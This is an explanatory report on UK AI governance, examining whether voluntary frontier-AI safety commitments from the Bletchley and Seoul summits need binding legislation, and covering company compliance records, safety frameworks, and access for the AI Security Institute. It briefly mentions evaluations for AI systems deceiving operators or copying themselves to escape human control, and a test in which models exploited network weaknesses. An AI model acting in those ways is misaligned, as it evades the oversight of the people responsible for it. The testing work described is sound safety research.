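# Whether voluntary AI summit commitments need binding law, and the UK's legislative options since 2023

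## What did companies promise at the AI summits, and what did British law require in 2023?

Since November 2023, governments and AI companies have met at a series of international AI summits, the first of which was held at Bletchley Park in England. At these summits, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, made public promises about how they would test their models and when they would hold one back. These commitments are voluntary, so no court or regulator can enforce them as such. Binding legislation, meaning an Act of Parliament or regulations made under one, creates duties, and a company that breaches them faces legal consequences.

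Britain had no AI statute when it hosted the first summit in the autumn of 2023, but it had two ready ways to legislate. Ministers could announce an AI bill in the King's Speech, which lists planned laws at the opening of a session of Parliament and took place five days after the summit closed. Parliament could also add AI clauses to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the DPDI Bill), which it was already considering. By December 2026 neither route had led to a dedicated AI Act.

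### The White House model and the Bletchley summit

The summit promises were modelled on eight commitments that several leading developers agreed with the Biden administration in July 2023. The White House published them in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do, using both company staff and outsiders. The companies also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They would reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do. The last two commitments, to prioritise research on social risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, are closer to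 statements of good intent. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The companies intended to keep their voluntary commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. Congress had not passed a law imposing such obligations when the British summit opened.

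At Bletchley on 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a joint statement published by the UK government. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because a model does not act as its makers intend, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country would develop policies suited to its own circumstances and legal system, but none committed to legislate. They encouraged companies to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but did not require it.

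The next day, leaders of ten countries and the EU held a smaller meeting with ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government, which chaired the meeting, summarised the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023). The news site Rappler reported that China did not attend the session or join the agreement on testing.

The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, both before and after release, and all participants agreed that developers have a responsibility to test. But the statement does not oblige companies to give an outside body access to test a model before release, and no company promised to delay a launch if a test went badly. Governments also accepted their role mainly for models developed in their own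 countries, and most of the participating developers were American.

In *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, a UK government press release issued the same day, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, called the outcome a historic agreement to test models together before and after release. He said that the public should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the same release that voluntary commitments were good but "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

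### The AI Safety Institute

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do the government's share of the testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. The government promised to fund AISI at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed the money.

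AISI had three functions at the start: to evaluate advanced models, to carry out research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its first evaluations were to cover four areas:

- help that a model might give to criminals or weapon-makers
- harm to society, such as manipulation or biased outputs
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

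The case for giving this work to the state was that companies did most testing of frontier models internally, where no outsider could verify the results, and that some tests need secret national security knowledge.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is not a regulator. It does not decide whether models are released or certify systems as safe, and its evaluations have no pass or fail result. It also had no right to access models when it was set up. Earlier in 2023 the leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems, but in November the UK government said only that it would seek the same for AISI. AISI did later get some access, and announced in its third progress report that it had begun testing models before deployment.

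In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The institute's legal position stayed the same. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) praised AISI as highly effective but noted that it still had no legal power to make a company share a model and relied on goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a select committee of MPs that examines policy and makes recommendations the government need not accept, made the same point a day later. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory powers for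 model access as the second of ten gaps in British AI policy.

### What sixteen companies signed at Seoul

Companies made their most detailed promises at the second summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included nearly all the big American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, when the government updated its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

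*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, opens by repeating the eight White House promises in their original order, as current best practice. It then adds roughly the following procedure.

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that it would regard as intolerable unless it can reduce them, and monitors how close a model is to crossing one.
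3. It explains what safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold, and what it will do if a model reaches it.
4. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework setting all this out before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to report publicly on how it was carrying out the framework.

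The fourth step is the strongest undertaking that any company gave at a summit, but it depends on a threshold that the company chooses for itself in the second step, so it does not amount to a ban on dangerous models. The government of the country where the company has its headquarters has a say in that choice only "as appropriate", and none of the sixteen first signatories had its headquarters in Britain. A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and may withhold commercially sensitive details if the harm from disclosing them would outweigh the benefit to society. On outside testing, the signatories agreed to consider the results of independent evaluations as appropriate and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their models, but they did not promise access before release.

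Governments also made a promise at Seoul. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers announced that 27 nations would develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. Shared thresholds would have solved much of the problem of companies choosing their own.

Neither of the later summits, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi a year later, turned any of the Seoul commitments into an enforceable duty. The companies' frameworks were due at the Paris summit, where dozens of countries signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign it.

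### The white paper and the laws already in force

Britain's domestic policy was older than the summits. In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which set five principles for anybody who develops or uses AI:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** a system should work reliably, and the people responsible for it should keep checking its risks.
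- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness:** a system should not undermine legal rights or discriminate unfairly.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should, where appropriate, be able to challenge a harmful decision.

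None of the five principles had legal force. Ministers left existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, to apply them using the powers they already had. Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator because they thought it would duplicate and confuse the work of the existing ones. They also chose not to legislate at first, arguing that rigid early rules would burden businesses, especially small ones, and would fit badly once the technology had moved on. In their view, a regulator that knows its own sector can judge a clothes shop's chatbot differently from one that helps to diagnose patients.

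The UK government left room for a law later. Once the principles had been in use for a while, and "when parliamentary time allows", it expected to place a due regard duty on regulators, which would oblige them to show that they had taken the principles into account. A regulator could still have concluded that its sector needed no action, and the duty would not have directly required anything of companies such as OpenAI or Google. Ministers would drop the plan if their monitoring suggested that the system worked without it.

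Meanwhile, existing British law already applied to AI. The Equality Act 2010 applies whether an employer's software or its managers discriminate against women. Data protection law, chiefly the UK version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the Data Protection Act 2018, requires organisations to process personal data fairly and restricts fully automated decisions. Product safety rules cover goods containing AI, including toys and medical devices. Consumer law gives buyers some protection, and financial firms answer to their own regulators. A person injured by an AI system may be able to sue for negligence, although ministers admitted that they did not yet know how well consumer law and the law of civil wrongs would fit such cases.

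The white paper works through the example of a recruitment firm that uses an AI tool to sort job applications. If the tool treats applicants unfairly, two regulators with powers over discrimination and personal data can already act. But if a developer finished training a large model that might help somebody make a pathogen, none of the laws above obliged the developer to test for that ability, tell the government about it, or wait before release. Those laws mostly regulate what people do with AI in a particular setting, while the Seoul commitments cover the model itself, before anybody uses it.

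The UK government conceded in the white paper that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall directly within the remit of any single regulator, and that this made them hard to govern. It considered specific rules for them premature, but raised the possibility of a legal duty to report models above a certain size, which officials could judge by the computing power used in training.

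### How a bill becomes law

A government needs an Act of Parliament to close that gap with binding duties, and both routes open in 2023 depended on parliamentary timetables and rules.

Parliament works in sessions, which usually last about a year but can run much longer. The monarch opens each one with the King's Speech. Ministers write the speech, which lists the main bills they plan to introduce. They may drop listed bills or introduce others, but a place in the speech matters because time for debate is scarce and the government controls most of it.

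A bill then goes through the same stages in the House of Commons and the House of Lords. After a formal first reading, members debate its general purpose at second reading, examine it line by line in committee, consider further changes at report stage and take a final view at third reading. Once both Houses agree on the text, the King gives Royal Assent and the bill becomes an Act.

Members can propose amendments only within a bill's scope, meaning the subjects it already covers. In the Commons, the Speaker or the committee's chair can refuse an amendment that falls outside that scope. In the Lords, officials advise on scope, but members enforce the rule themselves. Anyone who wants to add AI rules to a bill on another subject therefore has to show that they fall within its scope, and ministers can draft a bill narrowly to keep out unwelcome additions.

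A bill that has not finished its stages when the session ends normally lapses. Ministers can use a carry-over motion to continue a government bill in the next session from where it stopped, though usually only once. No bill can be carried across a general election. In the last days before Parliament dissolves, known as the wash-up, the government and the opposition negotiate over which unfinished bills to pass quickly. Contentious bills tend to fail because the opposition can wait for the election. The wash-up in May 2024 lasted two days, and the DPDI Bill did not pass.

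MPs and peers who are not ministers can also introduce bills, but few of these private members' bills become law. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays for them, opponents can talk until the time runs out, and a bill that has passed the Lords may never be debated in the Commons. The bills that pass nearly always have the government's support, or at least its consent.

Acts of Parliament often give ministers the power to fill in details through secondary legislation. For AI, those details might include the size of model that a duty covers or the tests that a developer must run. Ministers can update such rules in months without a new Act, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. Scrutiny is weaker, however, because Parliament can accept or reject secondary legislation but can almost never amend it. Courts can strike down rules that go beyond the powers in the parent Act. Without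 an Act on frontier AI, ministers had no general power to turn the Seoul commitments into regulations.

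## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Companies have kept some of their promises and fallen short on others, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a promise was kept. The White House created no system for monitoring the commitments it announced in July 2023, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who compared the promises with what companies have published. The record is more direct for testing before release, which depends on whether AISI received a model in time.

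### The White House commitments

The fullest check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored sixteen companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

The commitments were worded too loosely to score directly. For example, companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" without specifying how much power would be enough. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the original wording. Red-teaming became three questions: whether the company attacked its own models, whether it brought in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests covered all the risks listed in the commitment. They also defined what counted as a yes. To pass on trust and safety, a company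 had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

The researchers accepted as proof only what a company had published itself by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical papers, product policies and model cards (short documents describing a model and its tests). They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model. A company scored one point if its documents showed it had met the indicator, and zero if the documents fell short or the search found none. Two researchers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

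The average score was 53%, and no company met every indicator.

| Company | Signed | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
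| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, which may explain part of its score. The companies that signed in September 2023 had more than 15 months to publish something, so a lack of time does not explain their scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did better because the commitments were closer to how they already worked. If so, some of the high scores reflect what those companies would have done anyway.

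Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

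The next lowest average score was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half the companies scored zero. These scores are harder to excuse because a reward scheme only works if people know about it, whereas a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements quiet.

Of the sixteen companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public information with a government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. They were also the only ones whose red-teaming covered every risk on the list. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

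Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them passed largely by default because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of these eight had adopted a shared industry standard for recording where content came from. All sixteen companies published information about what their models can do, although they would have wanted to advertise that anyway.

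### What a score based on disclosure can show

A zero in this study means that the company published no adequate proof, not that it broke its promise. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a missing document is itself a failure only under that commitment. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, lost points there because it had not adequately reported its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. On model weights, by contrast, a company could have excellent security and still score zero, and disclosing its security measures in full could help a thief.

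A score can also overstate how well a company has kept its commitments, because Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies got the point for having a forum to share information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven could show that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks.

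Some commitments were also a poor fit for some companies. A promise to guard model weights matters less for a firm that mostly builds on other companies' models, so the average across sixteen companies understates how well the leading developers kept their commitments. Those developers, whose models were the ones that worried governments at Bletchley, scored between 67% and 83%.

The study has no baseline from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such promises in future report what they did about each one, perhaps six months later, and whether they would have done it anyway. The closest thing to such a report is an article in MIT Technology Review, which asked the first seven signatories in July 2024 what they had done. Six replied. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking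 and safety research than on information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues reached broadly the same conclusion from many more documents.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The main Seoul commitment is easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts twenty signatories, including the companies that joined after the summit. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and developed it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by the Seoul summit in May 2024. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, shortly after the deadline.

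At the latest count, in December 2025, still only twelve of the twenty signatories had complied. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI), were ten months past the deadline. They faced no penalty because the commitments do not include any.

Companies promised to apply their frameworks as well as publish them. To check that a company has applied the safeguards it promised for each threshold, an outsider would need the test results, evidence that the safeguards work, and an account of how the company made its decision. Some companies do not publish even the test results. A survey of thirteen Chinese developers by Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, found that only three had published the results of their risk evaluations.

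At least one company has clearly acted on its framework. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the framework. As a precaution, the company applied stricter protections, tightening the security of the model's weights and making the model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers. But Anthropic itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, has argued that pausing development costs so much that developers have a strong incentive to comply only superficially. He proposed that they set up internal audit teams to check compliance.

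Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that one company pausing alone does little for safety if others continue. METR's policy director worried that giving up fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without any single step causing alarm.

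Neither revision clearly broke the Seoul commitments, which let a company change its approach if it explains why. But less than two years after promising at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not control, Anthropic removed the matching promise from its own rules. The company may still choose to hold a model back, but it can also choose to end the pause. In November 2026, a Conservative MP, David Reed, asked ministers about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. In the exchange, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister neither disputed the decision nor gave a reason for it.

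Companies have also sometimes published reports on new models late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying it considered the first release experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them. The dispute is over whether an experimental model open to the public counts as a release, and the commitments include no procedure for designating someone to decide.

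### Practices that spread without a law

Supporters of the voluntary approach can fairly say that it changed what a large developer is expected to do. In the summer of 2023 no company had published a frontier safety framework. Within two years twelve had, before any American law required one. Several of these frameworks include commitments to share information outside the company. Anthropic undertook to tell "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that need more than its basic level of protection, though this wording does not cover the British government. Google DeepMind undertook to share information with "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical capability. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have also agreed to exchange information about risks with one another.

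Holden Karnofsky, who set out the general "if-then" form of these frameworks, argued that voluntary adoption could produce a prototype for later regulation. This is largely what happened. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the state laws in California and New York all rely on safety frameworks like the ones companies had already written. Legislators had working examples to copy, which they would not have had in 2023.

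Some of the apparently voluntary progress was backed by law, however. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release, but Chinese regulations had required providers of many public AI services to pass a security assessment since August 2023. Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. This makes it harder to tell from the biggest American companies' conduct since then whether voluntary promises work.

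### AISI's access to models before release

At Bletchley, the developers accepted that governments should help test new models, but they did not promise AISI access. In a May 2024 report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. It asked the next government to name any company that had refused access and to publish the company's reasons.

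Politico had reported a month earlier that OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI their forthcoming models, and that Anthropic had released a set of models that March before AISI had tested them. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, and said the company was working with AISI on how to do it.

Access then improved. Anthropic gave AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. By 2026 this was normal practice among the leading laboratories. For about two years, the leading companies broadly did what the Bletchley statement described.

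The arrangement faltered in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and the Financial Times reported that it had let comparable American organisations test the model but had not given it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, calls this the first time that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, though given the events of early 2024 it was more likely the first since regular testing began. AISI can examine a publicly available model after launch, as any customer can, but it could not do so with Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards and was not on general sale.

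Three weeks later the problem spread to OpenAI. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get access to them. The reason appeared to be political. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

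An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". This claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing models before release, unless American testers had gone first each time.

The same request may not explain the limits on Mythos 5.1. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to widen access. The company had reason to be careful, because in June the United States had temporarily restricted exports of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which in effect barred foreign users from both.

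In the clearest failure of the Bletchley arrangement, two companies with a record of cooperation appear to have put a request from their own government ahead of an informal understanding with Britain's. They broke no written undertaking to AISI, and the failure did not come from a company deciding that testing was too expensive or too slow.

The Trump administration soon withdrew the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. American developers could again share models with AISI early without going against their government's wishes, but the withdrawal gave them no new duty to do so.

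AISI has since published work that depends on a developer's help. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), released on 1 December, describes tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The network had been through a security review and contained no planted way in, so a model had to find and exploit a weakness by itself. Both Astra models succeeded. The researchers ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. OpenAI was evidently still cooperating, but the summary gives no test dates, so it is unclear whether AISI had the models before the public did.

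Two days later Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied to David Reed that AISI was on good terms with the leading developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing the most capable models before deployment. The reply published by UK Parliament does not list the models or mention the gap in September.

Safety commitments also need to cover more than access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's own. AISI could test every frontier model on time, find one dangerous, and still have to rely on the developer to delay the launch.

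### What staff and former staff told MPs

The same committee questioned people from inside the industry on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph's report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses. The first had four researchers, including former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The second had policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the third had AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and two senior officials.

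Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reported that Kokotajlo no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it pursued AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Kokotajlo also said that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements, and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous".

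This evidence matters for the scores from the White House study, which rest entirely on what companies chose to publish. If a company filters out unwelcome research before publication, its documents will make its conduct look better than it is, and OpenAI had the highest score. The two men are not a random sample of staff, though, because each either left over disagreements or has since taken a job in AI safety. Adler left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture might have changed since. In Koopman's account, neither man accused OpenAI of breaking a particular summit commitment.

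MPs put the former employees' evidence to the four companies and asked how they worked with AISI. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), published the next day. He added that senior officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act.

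## Why might a safety promise need a law behind it?

The case for a statute does not depend on companies acting in bad faith. Even a well-meaning developer may struggle to keep an expensive promise while its rivals are free to break theirs. The argument has five premises:

1. Safety work costs time and money.
2. When one company pays for it and others do not, the others gain.
3. Outsiders cannot check what a company keeps private.
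4. A pledge does not bind companies that never signed it.
5. A company can withdraw a promise when it starts to cost too much.

If all five hold, promises will weaken as models become more dangerous and safeguards more expensive. A law could then help by applying one rule to every developer and enforcing it with inspections and penalties.

### How far the record supports the argument

Safety work costs money, but the leading companies have been able to afford it so far. When it revised its safety framework in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on its own and at reasonable cost, but expected later safeguards to be much harder. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Safety research also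 takes time. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with biological work, but more powerful models come out before such studies finish, so a developer that waited for every result would always be selling an old model. Anthropic has experience of this work, but its view that the burden will become too great for one company is still a prediction.

There is less evidence on how much rivals gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure in which the harm from an AI system often falls on people who neither made nor bought it, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. It adds that companies investing heavily in safety may fall behind faster ones. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety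 restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame its rivals, and no company has published an estimate of the business it lost by being careful. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant predicted that market pressure would push companies to release models they privately expected to do great harm.

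Competition can also raise standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and Anthropic now commits to trying to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can offset the pressure to cut corners.

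There is much clearer evidence that voluntary promises are hard to check. Researchers have had to rely on what companies choose to publish, and AISI sees a model before release only if the developer agrees. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. They add that the company's earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause.

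Even with legal access to the same documents as a company's staff, a government inspector would often be unable to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic found that its own staff often could not tell, because the science of testing was not good enough.

A pledge does not cover companies that have not signed it, and some of those companies matter. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that Britain had no safety testing agreements with Chinese developers, although China was likely to produce highly capable models. The committee called it naive to think that voluntary agreements would be enough in the long term. A British statute would have a similar gap, though. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, outside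 the UK's jurisdiction, and that models whose weights anyone can download are hard to control once released.

Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is the best evidence that promises can be withdrawn. The company dropped it before reaching the levels at which keeping the promise would have become a burden, and it kept all its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund add that the promise had never been as firm as it looked. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and the next version widened this to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Many people had taken the commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. By July 2026 the company had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

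A company's promise can also weaken when its leadership changes. The Lords committee pointed to the turmoil at OpenAI in late 2023 as proof that the people a government makes a deal with can change overnight. Parliament can also repeal an Act, but it must do so in public, and the companies bound by the Act have no vote.

Another argument for legislation is about who has the right to decide, and it would hold even if every company kept every promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that developers write the commitments, define the risks and choose the tests, although their decisions affect people who had no say. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

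### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer can save £40m by skipping a safety test it promised to run, because it avoids paying for the test and reaches the market sooner. Under a voluntary pledge, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, which would cost the developer £50m in damage to its reputation. The expected cost of skipping the test is 20% of £50m, or £10m. A developer that cared only about money would skip the test and be £30m better off on average.

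Under a statute with audit powers, the chance of discovery rises to 80% and the company faces a £300m fine if caught. The expected cost of skipping the test is now £240m, six times the saving, so the company runs it.

| Arrangement | Chance of discovery | Loss if discovered | Expected cost of skipping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge alone | 20% | £50m | £10m | Skip the test |
| Pledge with audits | 80% | £50m | £40m | No difference |
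| Fine without audits | 20% | £300m | £60m | Run the test |
| Fine with audits | 80% | £300m | £240m | Run the test |

With these numbers, the fine deters skipping more than the audits do, but a fine alone leaves little margin. If the chance of discovery fell from 20% to 13%, the expected cost of skipping would fall to £39m, and skipping would be profitable again.

The size of the saving matters just as much. If launching before a rival were worth £300m, the company would do better to skip the test even under the statute. A fine that deters a small developer may be an ordinary business expense for a large one. If the law binds every rival, an honest company no longer falls behind by testing. But a company that secretly skipped the test would still get ahead, so the law needs inspections too.

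In some cases the law would not improve safety. If the reputational loss were £250m instead of £50m, the expected cost of skipping the test under the pledge would be £50m, more than the £40m cost of the test, so the company would test without being forced. This may be true of some leading developers, which sell to banks and governments that care about reliability. The law would also make no difference if the regulator hardly ever used it. If it fined only one in ten of the companies it caught, the expected cost of the fine would fall from £240m to £24m. A company with no business or assets in Britain could ignore the fine altogether. If the test cannot detect the danger, the law would make the company spend £40m without making anyone safer.

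The calculation also leaves out any harm to the public, which is the reason for wanting the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same market failure. A fine gives the company a financial reason to take that harm into account.

### Early rules and officials' knowledge

Opponents of an early statute argue that Parliament would lock in the wrong rules. The Lords committee recalled the "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of motor cars waving a red flag. It also gave an example of legislating too late. Seat belts were invented in 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. The committee concluded that extensive legislation aimed only at large language models was not yet appropriate, because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great.

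Anthropic's experience supports this objection. The company had to rethink the capability levels it began setting in 2023 because they were far more ambiguous than it expected. By 2026 it had redefined its threshold for models that automate AI research and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks. If Parliament had copied the 2023 list into an Act, it would have had to amend the Act to keep up.

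The usual answer to this objection is to put a general duty in the Act and leave thresholds and tests to secondary legislation. Health and safety law is built in much this way, and Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, told the Lords committee that it had proved remarkably durable. Rachel Coldicutt of the research group Careful Industries told peers that quick rules may be poor and have a chilling effect, but that waiting to legislate until after the harm means spending years unpicking established business models. She called for stronger direction from government and measures to prevent harm early. The objection is a good reason to keep technical detail out of an Act, but a much weaker reason to reject a duty to test and report.

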